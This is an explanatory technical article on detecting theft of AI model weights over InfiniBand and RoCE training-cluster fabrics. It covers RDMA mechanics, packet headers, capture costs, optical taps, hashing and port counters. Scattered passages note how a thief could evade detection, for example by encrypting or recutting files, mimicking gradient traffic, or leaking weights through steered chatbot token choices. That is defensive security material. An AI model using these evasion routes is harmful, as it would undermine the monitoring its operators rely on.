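# Monitoring InfiniBand and RoCE Traffic in AI Training Clusters

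## How training clusters move data over InfiniBand and RoCE

An AI training cluster is a group of servers whose accelerators, usually GPUs, work together on one model. Each accelerator does part of the calculation and has to exchange results with the others at every step, so operators connect the servers with a network far faster than those in ordinary data centers. The switches, links and network cards in this network are called the fabric. Two technologies are widely used for it, InfiniBand and RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet). Both support remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving that machine's operating system. InfiniBand has its own links, switches and addressing, while RoCE, whose current version is RoCEv2, sends InfiniBand's transport packets over Ethernet.

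Operators monitor these fabrics mainly to keep training jobs running, but a security team worries that someone will use the fabric to copy the model. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the file's size as the number of parameters times the bytes per value. At two bytes each, 400 billion parameters take up 800 gigabytes and a trillion take up 2 terabytes. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026), which describes the largest training clusters at OpenAI and Microsoft, reports speeds of up to 92 gigabytes per second per network card in a test across 42,000 GPUs. At that rate, one card moves 2 terabytes in about 22 seconds. The four cards in each server could together do it in less than six seconds if the receiving end had enough memory to hold the file. The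 same file would take 27 minutes over a 10 Gb/s internet connection. A monitoring system that takes readings once a minute may have only one reading that shows the copy over the fabric.

### The networks inside a cluster

A cluster has several networks, and the route a copy takes determines which tools could observe it. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, part of a reference design for clusters of its Rubin servers, describes a dedicated InfiniBand compute fabric for the accelerators, with eight ports per server. A second fabric, built from Ethernet switches, carries storage traffic over RoCEv2 and "in-band" management traffic, which includes job scheduling, user logins, a slower tier of storage and the uplink to code repositories and data sources outside the cluster. Storage and in-band traffic share physical switches but are kept separate by VXLAN, a scheme for running several virtual networks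 over one physical network. A separate "out-of-band" network connects to the management ports of servers, switches and power equipment, so that administrators can repair a machine whose main connections are down.

Network engineers call traffic between machines inside the data center east-west, and traffic between the data center and the outside world north-south. NVIDIA uses "north-south" more broadly to cover its whole Ethernet fabric, including storage traffic that never leaves the data center.

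In this design, all the uplinks connect to the Ethernet side. Weights copied across the compute fabric therefore only reach another server in the same cluster, and moving them out takes a second, probably slower transfer. A thief who can read the stored copy of the model does not need to use the compute fabric. Some copies between accelerators also bypass it, because accelerators in the same server or rack usually have shorter, faster "scale-up" links.

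Other operators also use Ethernet for the compute fabric, which the industry often calls the back-end network. Ethernet made up about two thirds of data center switch sales in AI clusters in the first quarter of 2026, according to figures from market researcher Dell'Oro in Communications Today's *AI network ethernet switch sales more than double in Q1 2026*. InfiniBand sales more than tripled in the same quarter, so defenders have to plan for both. Back-end Ethernet sales more than doubled in the third quarter, according to Dell'Oro Group's *AI Back-End Ethernet Sales More Than Double in 3Q2026* (2026).

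New network cards usually run at 800 Gb/s. NVIDIA's ConnectX-9 reaches that speed over either InfiniBand or RoCE, according to NVIDIA's *Key Components of DGX SuperPOD*. The switches that Araujo and colleagues describe forward 51.2 Tb/s, enough for 64 ports at 800 Gb/s. Converge Digest reported in March 2026 that Broadcom was shipping Tomahawk 6, a switch chip with twice that capacity (102.4 Tb/s), in production volume, and Marvell (2026) announced a rival chip in June. Shipments of 1.6 Tb/s ports have passed one million, according to DIGITIMES's *全球AI後端乙太網路交換器3Q26銷售額倍增 1.6T出貨破百萬埠* (2026).

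A port can be slower than the card it belongs to. OpenAI and Microsoft split each 800 Gb/s card into four 200 Gb/s links or eight 100 Gb/s links, and run each link to a different switch. This lets them connect over 100,000 GPUs with two tiers of switches, where a conventional design would need more tiers. It also means a copy through one card shows up as four or eight smaller streams, each on a different switch.

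### One RDMA write, step by step

Suppose a program on server A needs to write a block of weights into server B's memory. Programs at both ends first register a region of memory with their network cards. Registration pins the region in place and produces keys, including a remote key (R_Key) that a remote machine must present to access it. Each program also creates a queue pair (QP), the send and receive queues that form one endpoint of an RDMA connection. Each QP has a 24-bit number. The programs exchange these numbers, and B's program sends A's the address and remote key of its region. The operating systems take part in this setup but not in the transfer itself.

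*RDMACell* (Yang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) explains how A sends the data. The program on A writes a work request describing the data and posts it to the send queue with a library function, `ibv_post_send`. A's card processes the requests in order. For each one, it fetches the data directly from memory, splits it into packets, adds headers and sequence numbers, and sends them. B's card checks the remote key and writes each payload to its place in memory. When the transfer is finished, A's card can add an entry to a completion queue, where the program on A finds it.

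No software runs on B. A plain RDMA write raises no completion event at the receiver, and Yang and colleagues point out that the receiving program cannot tell from the hardware when all the data has arrived. Programs that need to know use write-with-immediate, a variant that carries a 32-bit value and does raise an event. One-sided writes make up most of the communication in large-scale training, so the receiver usually gets no completion event.

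In an RDMA read, data moves the other way. A's card requests a region of B's memory, and B's card returns it. If B holds the weights, A can read them without B's processor executing any instructions for the transfer. *The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport* (Sohan, Spada and colleagues, 2026) specifies that MRC, the modified RoCE transport that OpenAI and Microsoft use, supports only writes. On a write-only fabric, a thief would have to get software running on the machine that holds the weights and send them out from there.

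The usual host security tools miss RDMA data because they sit in, or depend on, the kernel's network code, which the data bypasses as it moves from memory to card to wire. A host firewall tests packets as they pass through that code, capture programs such as tcpdump receive copies of packets from the kernel, and flow logs list the connections that programs open through the operating system. NVIDIA's InfiniBand security guide describes the reliable transport as hardware with "no software access to the protocol". Because the kernel helps create the queue pairs, an agent on the server can still list them and name the programs that own them, but it cannot find out from the kernel how much data each pair has carried. Some cards can pass copies of RDMA packets to a capture program, but not at anything near full speed for long.

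The host's network card does check the remote key. NVIDIA builds this check into the silicon, so an attacker with root access to the server cannot switch it off. But the key is an access token with no cryptography behind it, and the program that owns the memory hands it out. Passing the check therefore shows that some program on the target machine allowed the transfer, but not that the company did.

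### Addresses

On InfiniBand, switches forward packets by local identifier (LID). The subnet manager, the software that discovers the network and sets its routes, assigns a LID to each endpoint and may later assign a different one. Identifying a machine from a recorded LID therefore also requires the subnet manager's records. The GUID, a 64-bit number stored in the device's flash memory, is a more lasting identifier, but NVIDIA warns that a compromised card could report a false one.

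The partition key, a 16-bit value in every data packet, separates groups of machines. Fifteen bits identify the partition, and the remaining bit marks the holder as a full or limited member. Two ports can communicate only if the fifteen bits match and at least one port is a full member, so limited members can reach full members but not each other. The receiving card checks the key, and the neighboring switch can check it too. A program cannot choose its own partition, because the subnet manager writes the partition key tables. A copy between two machines with no partition in common should therefore fail, but the key does not block a copy within a partition unless both ports are limited members.

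RoCEv2 uses ordinary IP addresses, which a security team can look up in its existing inventory. Every RoCEv2 packet goes to UDP port 4791, so the destination port identifies the traffic as RDMA but not which program sent it or why. The source port doesn't show this either, because senders vary it to spread their connections over equally good paths, which Ethernet switches choose by hashing each packet's addresses and ports. Two servers may have hundreds of queue pairs open between them, carrying gradients, stored copies of the model and other data. To tell these queue pairs apart, an observer has to read past the UDP header.

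### Packet headers

From the transport header inward, an InfiniBand packet and a RoCEv2 packet have the same layout.

| Part of the packet | InfiniBand | RoCEv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Link header | Source and destination LIDs | Ethernet addresses |
| Network header | Global route header, needed only between subnets | Source and destination IP addresses |
| UDP header | None | Destination port 4791 |
| Base transport header (BTH) | Operation, partition key, destination QP, sequence number | Same |
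| RDMA extended header (RETH) | Memory address, remote key, length; on the first packet of a write | Same |
| Payload | Up to 4,096 bytes | Same |

The BTH takes up 12 bytes. Lin and Zhang (2026) list its fields in *Export of RoCEv2 Base Transport Header (BTH) Information*, a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that sets internet standards. An 8-bit operation code gives the kind of packet, such as the first, middle or last of a write. The header also holds a 16-bit partition key, the 24-bit number of the destination queue pair and a 24-bit packet sequence number; flags and reserved bits fill the rest. An ordinary write does not carry the number of the sending queue pair, so the data and its acknowledgments carry different queue pair numbers, and nothing in the BTH links them.

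The RETH is the most informative header for a defender because it contains the length of the whole write, the destination address and the remote key. In ordinary InfiniBand and RoCEv2, only the first packet of a write has it. The receiving card stores the address and places the later packets by their order. With 4,096-byte payloads, the RETH is in one of eight packets for a 32-kilobyte write, and one of about 244,000 for a one-gigabyte write. An observer who misses that packet sees a long run of "middle" packets to some queue pair, none of which shows how much data is still to come.

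MRC, which has carried training traffic for OpenAI's recent frontier models, changes this layout. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) announced its public release in May, after joint development with Microsoft and four chip companies. MRC sends the packets of one queue pair over many paths at once, so they arrive out of order, and every packet must carry the memory address and key that the receiving card needs to place it. This helps anyone reading headers, but other changes make monitoring harder. MRC keeps UDP port 4791 but uses its own operation codes, so software written for plain RoCEv2 will misread its packets. The source port can differ between packets, typically cycling through 128 to 256 path values for each queue pair, so a tool that groups packets by address and port would split one transfer into scores of small ones. In the OpenAI and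 Microsoft clusters, each packet also has two IPv6 headers. The outer destination address encodes the path through the switches, and the inner one is the address of the receiving card. Sohan and colleagues still call RoCEv2's reliable connection, the mode with ordered and acknowledged delivery, the dominant open standard in production AI clusters.

### Collective operations

Most writes on a compute fabric belong to collective operations, which are coordinated exchanges among many accelerators. In an all-reduce, each accelerator starts with its own gradients (the corrections it has computed for the weights) and all of them end with the sum. In an all-gather, each starts with one piece of the data and all end with the whole. In an all-to-all, each accelerator sends a different piece to every other. Some ways of dividing up a model use all-gather on the weights, so large transfers of weights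 between machines can be a routine part of training.

With in-network reduction, switches add up the servers' data in transit. If eight servers each send a gigabyte of gradients to a switch, it can pass a single gigabyte of sums to the next tier. NVIDIA's version for InfiniBand is called SHARP, and *ScaleAcross* (2026) rates InfiniBand with SHARP as the performance ceiling for AI collectives. In-network reduction undermines a natural way of checking a network, which is to compare the data entering a switch with the data leaving it. In this example, the switch receives eight gigabytes and sends on one without losing anything, and the data it sends doesn't match what any server sent.

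### Where a defender can observe the fabric

Because this traffic bypasses the host's operating system, monitoring data has to come from the network cards, the switches, the cables and the software that runs the network.

| Source of evidence | Layer it observes | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Port counters | Link, at one port of a switch or card | Running totals of data, packets and errors |
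| Subnet manager logs | InfiniBand's control software | Devices joining and leaving, addresses, routes; no data traffic |
| Fabric managers, such as NVIDIA's UFM | Control software, plus the counters of many ports | Events, topology and counter readings in one place |
| Packet sampling (sFlow) | Link to transport headers, at an Ethernet switch | The opening bytes of about one packet in every N, plus periodic port counters |
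| Flow records (IPFIX) | IP and UDP | Summaries of flows; the existing standard has no fields for the BTH |
| Streaming telemetry | Switch and card hardware | Counters and queue measurements, sent out at short intervals |
| Taps | The physical link | A copy of the whole signal, for as long as the monitor behind it can keep up |

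## Why recording every packet is impractical

A complete recording of the fabric's traffic would answer most questions about a copied model. An investigator could reassemble the payloads, compare them with the weights file, and see which machine sent them, which received them and when. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that the German stock exchange uses dozens of specialized devices to record trading traffic in full. The fabric of a training cluster carries far too much data to record in full, but a defender can record traffic at a few places that a stolen model is likely to pass through.

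### The arithmetic

At full load, a 51.2 Tb/s switch forwards 6.4 terabytes per second, or about 553 petabytes (PB) a day. For a whole cluster, data is best counted where it enters the fabric, because a packet may cross several switches and recording it at each one would store duplicates. If 100,000 accelerators each have one 400 Gb/s port, together they can send 5 PB per second into the fabric, or 432,000 PB a day.

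Real clusters don't run every link at full capacity, since accelerators spend part of each training step computing. But even at 10 percent load, the switch passes 55 PB a day and the cluster 43,200 PB. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) price a 28 TB hard drive at 500 euros in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a design for monitoring a data center's outside links. At that price, storing one day of the cluster's traffic at 10 percent load would take 1.5 million drives and cost about 770 million euros.

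Packet recorders write every packet they receive to disk with a timestamp. FMADIO's *Think Bigger* specifies 200 Gb/s sustained and 1,440 TB of storage in a unit two rack slots high. GL Communications' *400 Gbps Packet Capture and Analysis* describes a faster machine that records both directions of a 400 Gb/s link, 800 Gb/s in total, onto up to 600 TB of solid-state drives. Endace (2025) sells a slower one with 3 PB. These are the makers' own figures. Tolly's *cPacket cStor® 200S Packet Capture & Analytics Observability Node*, a test that cPacket sponsored, found that the company's recorder kept every packet at 200 Gb/s.

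| Recorder | Sustained rate | Storage | Time to fill at that rate | 400 Gb/s ports covered at full load | Units for one 51.2 Tb/s switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMADIO | 200 Gb/s | 1,440 TB | 16 hours | Half of one, in one direction | 256 |
| GL Communications | 800 Gb/s | 600 TB | 100 minutes | One, in both directions | 64 |
| Endace | 60 Gb/s | 3,000 TB | 4.6 days | About a seventh of one, in one direction | 854 |
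| cPacket, in the Tolly test | 200 Gb/s | 220 TB | 2.4 hours | Half of one, in one direction | 256 |

At 10 percent load, seven of the fastest recorders could keep up with one switch's average traffic. But training traffic comes in bursts, because many accelerators finish a calculation and exchange results at the same moment, and recorders sized for the average would lose packets during those bursts. Even at that size, the whole cluster would need 5,000 recorders, and their disks would fill in 100 minutes. The recorders would then overwrite earlier packets, so if a theft were discovered the next day, the record of it would already be gone.

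GL Communications' *Continuous 400 Gbps Packet Recording and Intelligent Traffic Analysis* (2026) advertises continuous recording for "weeks to months". With 600 TB of storage, the recorder can run for four weeks only if the link averages about 2 Gb/s, or 0.25 percent of the recorder's rated speed.

A recorder on the right link could easily store a stolen copy of the weights, since two terabytes would take up a third of one percent of its storage. But a cluster has hundreds of thousands of links, and a thief can choose among many of them, so it is difficult to have a recorder on the right one.

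### Getting a copy of the packets

Ethernet switches can copy packets for a recorder through port mirroring, which sends a duplicate of each packet on one port out of another. NVIDIA's *SPAN and ERSPAN* describes a local version (SPAN) and a version that wraps the duplicates in new headers and routes them to a collector elsewhere (ERSPAN). NVIDIA's recent Ethernet switches support four or eight mirror destinations, depending on the mode. On a switch with 64 ports of equal speed, using eight as destinations leaves 56 to monitor, so at full load the duplicates would need seven times the available capacity. The switch discards duplicates that don't fit. An overloaded destination can also fill the switch's packet buffers, and the switch may then drop production traffic too. At a steady 10 percent load the duplicates would fit, but bursts could still overload the destinations.

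InfiniBand operators may not be able to mirror ports. In *How to configure Port mirroring on MQM9700 Switch*, a thread about a 400 Gb/s InfiniBand model, NVIDIA's support staff told pbayyareddy that InfiniBand switches cannot mirror ports, by design and under the InfiniBand specification. Yet Croucher (2011), in *Capturing infiniband packets on the wire*, recalled mirroring ports on a client's InfiniBand switches, including remote ones, to a dedicated capture server. At least some older switches evidently had the feature, so a defender has to check the model in use.

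The network card can also make the copy. NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Fabric Utilities* documents ibdump, a program that saves one card's InfiniBand traffic to a file for the packet analyzer Wireshark. It doesn't support virtual functions, the slices of a card that cloud operators assign to virtual machines, so it can't capture traffic from those slices on shared servers. For RoCE, NVIDIA's *Offloaded Traffic Sniffer* (2025) explains how to run tcpdump on the RDMA device to capture packets that bypass the kernel. NVIDIA warns that capturing these packets can slow them down.

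Both tools send the copied packets through a server that is already busy. An 800 Gb/s card at full speed would fill a terabyte of memory in ten seconds. Croucher called the load "very significant" in 2011, when a server's internal bus could not carry even one port at full speed. He was answering a user whose ibdump files contained inbound packets but no outbound ones. Anyone who controls the server can also switch the capture off.

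A network card designed for capture can avoid the slowdown. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) presents an experimental one built on an FPGA, a chip with reprogrammable circuits. Its sniffer can leave out payloads to save space. It records both directions of a 100 Gb/s link without slowing the traffic, but new cards run at 800 Gb/s.

### Optical taps and the light they cost

An optical tap is a passive splitter that sends a fixed share of the light in a fiber to a monitor and the rest to the normal receiver. It doesn't rely on the server or the switch, it has no buffer to overflow, and software on the fabric cannot turn it off. However, splitting the light weakens the signal at both the receiver and the monitor. The loss in decibels (dB) is −10 log₁₀(*f*), where *f* is the fraction of the light each one gets. A 90/10 splitter causes a loss of 0.46 dB at the receiver and 10 dB at the monitor, while an even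 split causes a loss of 3 dB at each.

Every link has a loss budget, the most light it can lose before the receiver starts to fail. By Cankaya's figures, the budget for a 100-meter, 400 Gb/s link over single-mode fiber (the narrow-core kind suited to longer distances) can be as low as 2.7 dB, depending on how much light the connectors reflect. Four pairs of connectors use 1.4 dB and the fiber uses 0.04 dB. A 90/10 splitter adds 0.46 dB of loss, plus up to 0.2 dB for imperfections and 0.1 dB for two splices. That leaves about 0.5 dB. A 50/50 splitter would exceed the whole budget by itself.

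Cankaya's summary lists 90/10 and 95/5 taps as feasible on single-mode links between groups of servers, but a margin of 0.5 dB is at the bottom of the range that the study defines as marginal. Cankaya also cites measurements from Meta's data centers, where the amount of light reaching receivers varies widely from link to link, and expects even 0.5 dB of extra loss to raise the failure rate across a fleet. One brief link failure can disrupt a training job that depends on every accelerator.

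The monitor's share of the light becomes harder to read as links get faster. A 90/10 splitter on a 400 Gb/s link gives the monitor between −10 and −7 dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt), and the best simple detector Cankaya found for that signal needs about −9.7 dBm. For the faster signal in 1.6 Tb/s links, the best such detector needs −4.8 dBm, so the tap would probably need an amplifier. Many short links use multimode fiber, which has a wider core and works with cheaper lasers. No suitable amplifier exists for multimode fiber, and Cankaya doesn't expect passive taps to work on those links.

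Copper cables, which are common within racks, are even harder to tap. At the newest speeds, the electrical signal can lose up to 45 dB along the way, leaving too little for a passive device to split. A tap would need active electronics in the live path to decode the signal and transmit a new one. This would add at least 60 nanoseconds of delay at each hop, and a chip vendor would have to add an output for the copy. Alternatively, the switch's maker, and only the maker, could build a monitoring output into the switch chip. Cankaya expects either approach to take at least a year of work before manufacturing could begin.

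### Keeping less than everything

A monitor can store much less data by keeping only part of each packet or recording only at certain times. The table gives the volumes for one 51.2 Tb/s switch at full load, which passes about 1.5 billion packets a second if each carries 4,096 bytes of payload.

| Method | What it keeps | Volume per day | What it can prove about a copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
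| Full capture | Every byte | 553 PB | That the weights passed, if the investigator can read the payloads |
| Header-only capture | The first 72 bytes of each packet | 9.6 PB | Which machines exchanged how much data, and when |
| Hashing | A 32-byte fingerprint of each payload | 4.3 PB | That a known piece of data passed, if nobody altered it |
| Triggered capture | Every byte, on chosen ports around the time of an alarm | Depends on the alarms | The same as full capture, for the traffic it catches |

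Header-only capture depends on cutting the packet in the right place. On a RoCEv2 packet with ordinary IPv4 addresses, the BTH ends at byte 54 and the RETH, which gives the length of the write, ends at byte 70. NVIDIA's *Port Mirroring* lists a default of 64 bytes for shortened copies and describes this as enough for the Ethernet and IP headers. That default includes the BTH but cuts off the RETH before the length. On MRC packets, it doesn't reach the BTH because their two IPv6 headers take up 80 bytes. Operators of NVIDIA's Cumulus Linux switches can choose any multiple of four bytes up to 4,088, so 72 would be enough for RoCEv2.

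In the 100,000-accelerator cluster, headers alone would still amount to about 750 PB a day at 10 percent load. Most of them are redundant. Only the first packet of a long write has a RETH, so a monitor that kept just those packets would need very little storage. NVIDIA's mirroring rules cannot select these packets, because they match on addresses, protocols, ports and TCP flags, which are the same for every packet of the write. An FPGA behind a tap could select them by reading the operation code. The record would show that one server sent 2 TB to another, but loading a stored copy of the model at the start of a job could produce the same headers.

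Hashing can identify the content without storing it. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any piece of data into a 32-byte value. The same input always gives the same value, and nobody can work back from the value to an unknown input. A defender who has the weights file can hash it in advance, piece by piece, and search the log for those values. For a 2 TB file in 4,096-byte pieces, the list has about 490 million entries and takes up 16 GB. A match would be very strong evidence that part of the file crossed the link, although a legitimate transfer of the weights would also match. The absence of a match proves little, because a thief can change the hashes by compressing the file, encrypting it or cutting it at different points.

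Triggered capture starts recording whole packets when something else raises an alarm. If the alarm comes from software that reads counters once a minute, a 22-second copy may be over before recording starts. Some recorders, including the one from GL Communications, can record in a loop and overwrite the oldest data, so someone who reacts within 100 minutes can still save the evidence. This requires the recorder to be on the right link beforehand. Sensible places are the storage servers that hold the model and the servers through which data can leave the compute fabric. Hardware filters can narrow the recording to particular addresses, but a filter for UDP port 4791 selects all RoCE traffic, which is nearly everything on a compute fabric.

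Inspecting the payloads could also trigger the alarm. The card in *RoCE BALBOA* runs a small neural network on every packet it receives to catch malware on its way into memory. The neural network flagged 97.8 percent of packets that contained only executable code, and 89.4 percent where the code was part of a larger message. It was trained to distinguish programs from spreadsheets, images and text. Distinguishing weights from gradients is harder because both are long lists of floating-point numbers, and the experiment did not attempt it.

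### What encryption leaves readable

Encryption makes full capture and hashing much less useful, but how much an observer can still read depends on where the encryption happens. If the thief's program encrypts the weights before sending them, every header stays readable, including the length of each write, and only the payload looks random. Random-looking payloads could be a clue on a fabric that normally carries unencrypted gradients, whose bytes follow recognizable patterns. Encrypting on ordinary processors takes time. *RoCE BALBOA* reports that a 16-core processor encrypted about 3.6 GB/s in tests, so 2 TB would take about nine minutes. A thief could avoid the delay by encrypting the file beforehand or using the accelerators.

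Network equipment can encrypt too. The experimental card encrypts at 100 Gb/s and adds only 25 nanoseconds of delay. It uses ECB, a simple mode in which identical input blocks give identical output blocks, so an observer could still notice repeated data. IPsec, a standard for encrypting IP traffic, hides the UDP header and everything after it, including queue pair numbers and write lengths. The IP addresses, packet sizes and timing remain visible. MACsec encrypts each Ethernet link separately, so a tap on the cable can read little more than the Ethernet addresses. The switches at each end decrypt the packets, so port mirroring can still deliver readable copies. With all these methods, an observer can still measure roughly how much data passed.

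When the operator turns on the encryption, it can usually store the keys and decrypt a recording later. The exception is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that hides keys even from the machine's owner. Cankaya reported in April 2026 that most frontier AI computing ran on unencrypted internal fabrics. NVIDIA is moving toward encryption, but Cankaya expected low-overhead encrypted RDMA to require NVIDIA's Rubin-generation hardware or later. The operator still can't decrypt data that a thief encrypted, because it doesn't have the thief's key.

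### Recording at fewer points

Cankaya agrees that nobody can store all the traffic between accelerators, but argues that monitoring can work without storing it all. The study is about international agreements in which one country checks how another uses its AI data centers and neither trusts the other. A company guarding its own weights has an easier task, because it can trust its own network taps and knows what the weights look like.

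Recording is cheapest on the link between the data center and the outside world. Cankaya estimates that a unit of 256 GPUs running a chatbot produces about 385,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. Each token travels in a wrapper of about 250 bytes, so the unit sends out 0.77 Gb/s. A data center with 200,000 GPUs would send about 600 Gb/s, which is within the rated speed of a single GL Communications recorder. Cankaya estimates that the hardware to tap and hash 100 times as much traffic would cost $885,000, about 0.01 percent of the cost of the data center.

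These figures cover only chatbot output, and Cankaya calls them a minimum. A training cluster also brings in datasets and may send backups of the model to other sites, and Cankaya had no data on real clusters' external traffic. But the hundredfold allowance leaves ample margin for these transfers, and any weights stolen over the network must cross this boundary. Full recording there is therefore much more worthwhile than any recording on the compute fabric.

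The Oxford design by Cankaya and colleagues would hash everything that crosses the boundary. A gateway rewrites header fields that could hide a message, releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries little information, and hashes the payloads. The inspector receives only the hashes, while the operator keeps the original data. When the inspector picks a hash, the operator must produce data that matches it. If the traffic is encrypted, the gateway hashes the encrypted form and the operator also stores the keys. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 GPUs would produce 1,260 PB of output a year, which would fill disks costing about 22.5 million euros. Storing a hash for every token would add 200 PB, though hashing larger pieces would reduce that.

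This approach can help a company detect theft without anyone having to recognize the weights. If a hash matches no legitimate record, unexplained data has left the data center, whether or not it was encrypted. A thief could still hide data in the chatbot's answers by steering the random choices between words. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could leak 0.1 bits per token even if the inspector reruns the model to check its answers. At 200,000 GPUs, that is 40 Mb/s, enough to remove a 1 TB model in under three days. This assumes a data center running at capacity and a thief who controls every answer, so a real insider would probably need much longer. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated the gateway in software at about 39 Mb/s but have not built it.

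Cankaya would tap the storage network next. Hashes there could show when someone read the weights file, often the first step in stealing it. Storage traffic is bursty, averaging about 3 GB/s with peaks of 40 GB/s in figures from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, so several units could share the hashing hardware. The study gives two estimates of the cost, 0.3 to 0.5 percent and 0.6 to 0.75 percent of the cost of the data center. Its parts list supports the lower estimate if the storage network already has suitable fiber links, and the higher one if the operator has to install them.

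Cankaya proposes randomly sampling traffic on the links between accelerators, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) had suggested. Every link that leaves a 256-GPU unit would have a splitter, and an optical switch would connect one link at a time to a recorder. Cankaya estimates the traffic at 204.8 Tb/s, from eight switches that each have 64 ports at 400 Gb/s, and a 0.01 percent sample at about 20 Gb/s. The traffic figure counts all 512 ports, but the cost estimate allows for 256 fibers. Perhaps half the ports face into the unit, which would leave 256 outgoing links that carry a total of 204.8 Tb/s across both directions.

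Even then, there are more than 256 fibers to monitor. Each direction of a link normally needs its own fiber, which makes 512, and a common type of 400 Gb/s link uses four in each direction, which makes 2,048. An optical switch with 256 inputs could reach only part of that traffic. Cankaya lists links that spread data over several fibers among the unresolved problems, along with whether the weak monitor signal needs amplification. The recorder also has to be faster than 20 Gb/s. One link out of 256 carries 0.4 percent of the traffic, so a 0.01 percent sample means recording both directions of a link, 800 Gb/s in total, for about a fortieth of the time.

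Cankaya estimates that the sampling hardware would cost $25,000 per unit, or 0.2 percent of the unit's price, and about $10 million for 100,000 GPUs. Placing taps closer to the accelerators could raise the cost to 1.5 percent of the unit's price. The hardware would capture fragments with their contents intact, and a defender could search the weights file for each one. A copy between two servers in the same unit may never cross the outgoing links, and taps on those links would then miss it at any sampling rate.

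## Port counters and the byte totals they give

Every port on a switch or network card counts the traffic passing through it. The hardware adds each packet's length to a running total, which keeps up with the link at any speed and needs almost no storage, whereas a full recording of the traffic would be hard to store. If someone copies a 2 TB model from one server to another, the sent total at the first server's port and the received total at the second's both rise by slightly more than 2 TB. The switch ports in between also count the copy.

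### Which bytes the hardware counts

InfiniBand has two main data counters for each port, PortXmitData for data sent and PortRcvData for data received. *Definitions of Managed Objects for the InfiniBand Performance Management Agent (PMA)* (Harnedy, 2004), a draft internet standard that restates definitions from the InfiniBand specification, specifies that both counters include every byte between the marker that starts a packet and its final checksum. The totals therefore include headers as well as payloads, and they may include damaged packets. They exclude link packets, the short messages that neighboring ports exchange to control data flow.

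For a full packet in the middle of a write, the port counts 4,120 bytes: an 8-byte link header, the 12-byte BTH, 4,096 bytes of payload and a 4-byte inner checksum. A 2 TB file takes about 488 million of these packets, which add 2.012 TB to the total. If the sender retransmits any of them, the port counts them again.

Ethernet ports count slightly more bytes for the same file. *The Interfaces Group MIB* (McCloghrie and Kastenholz, 2000) defines the standard interface counters, which on Ethernet cover each frame from its addresses through its final checksum. With the same payload, a RoCEv2 packet over IPv4 adds 4,158 bytes to the counter, so the 2 TB file adds about 2.030 TB.

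Some hardware also counts every bit on the line, including those sent when the link has no packets to carry. A proposed change to the Linux driver for NVIDIA's cards, *net/mlx5e* (2026), would let administrators read one such counter, `rx_bits_phy`, which they need to calculate error rates. The existing `rx_bytes_phy` appears to count only traffic, so it is the one to use when looking for a copy.

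### The four-byte unit

InfiniBand's data counters go up by one for every four bytes, so a defender has to multiply each reading by four to get bytes. This is easy to miss in the documentation. NVIDIA's *Supported Port Counters and Events*, part of the manual for the fabric manager UFM, labels the transmit counter "Xmit Data (in bytes)" but defines it as the number of octets divided by 4. Its entry for received data also lists packet contents as excluded, while Harnedy includes them. The exclusion is almost certainly an error, because a counter that left out packet contents would have nothing to count.

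NVIDIA's *High-Frequency (Primary) Telemetry Fields* defines PortXmitDataExtended as the data sent "in bytes" during the sample period, which suggests that UFM has already subtracted the previous reading and multiplied by four. The raw data counters use four-byte units on links with one, two or four lanes (parallel signal paths), although the Linux kernel's *sysfs interface common for all infiniband devices* attributes the division by four to "lanes".

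An old mailing list thread, *PortXmitWait*, includes a reading that can be used to check this. An administrator cleared the counters on a switch and read them ten seconds later. PortXmitData on one port was 90,419,517, which the tool displayed as 344.923MB. The tool had converted the unit correctly, since four times the reading is 361.7 million bytes, or 344.923 binary megabytes of 1,048,576 bytes each. Anyone who took the raw number for bytes would have put the traffic at 90 MB. The same mistake would make a 2 TB copy look like 500 GB, which a defender might dismiss as too small to be the model.

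Dividing the data counter by the packet counter can show whether an unfamiliar tool has already converted the data total to bytes. The counted part of an InfiniBand packet is at most about 4,180 bytes, or about 1,045 units of four bytes. If the average per packet is near 4,000, the tool is reporting bytes.

### The main counters

| What the port counts | InfiniBand counters | Closest Ethernet equivalent |
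|---|---|---|
| Data, in four-byte units on InfiniBand and bytes on Ethernet | PortXmitData, PortRcvData | ifHCOutOctets, ifHCInOctets |
| Packets | PortXmitPkts, PortRcvPkts | Separate totals for unicast, multicast and broadcast packets |
| Clock ticks in which the port had data to send but sent none | PortXmitWait | Counters of pause messages |
| Outbound packets that the port dropped | PortXmitDiscards | ifOutDiscards |
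| Packets that a switch port blocked | PortXmitConstraintErrors, PortRcvConstraintErrors | None; counts of packets that access rules drop come closest |
| Data by class of traffic | PortXmitDataSL, PortRcvDataSL | Per-priority counters |

The constraint errors are the most useful of these for catching someone who tries to cross a partition boundary. A switch port that checks partition keys adds one to the count for each packet that fails. The OpenFabrics Alliance's *Overview of Error Counters* says the count also includes packets that fail an IP version check and "raw" packets that the operator has chosen to filter. A rising count shows that the switch blocked packets, but not which machine the sender was trying to reach.

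Discards and transmit wait are mainly signs of congestion. A port discards outbound packets when it is inactive, when a packet is too long for the next link, or when a packet has waited too long. The OpenFabrics Alliance says transmit wait counts packets that had to wait, whereas NVIDIA and the Linux kernel documentation say it counts ticks. A large copy could raise transmit wait by competing with training traffic for the same links. But the OpenFabrics Alliance notes that the counter is almost never zero, so a high value is weak evidence of theft.

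InfiniBand can also count data by service level, a label that marks a packet's class of traffic, or by virtual lane, one of the separate queues that share a link. These counters are optional. According to NVIDIA's *ibdiagnet InfiniBand Fabric Diagnostic Tool User Manual v2.21*, ibdiagnet collects them only on request and only from devices that support them. The settings in NVIDIA's *Port Counters* show that UFM's telemetry collector also needs an extra option. If an operator gives storage and gradients different service levels, a defender can watch storage traffic separately. However, a program normally sets the service level of its own queue pairs, so a thief could choose the one that gradients use. The per-lane counters in ibdiagnet are less useful here because they count errors and corrections on each signal path, not data.

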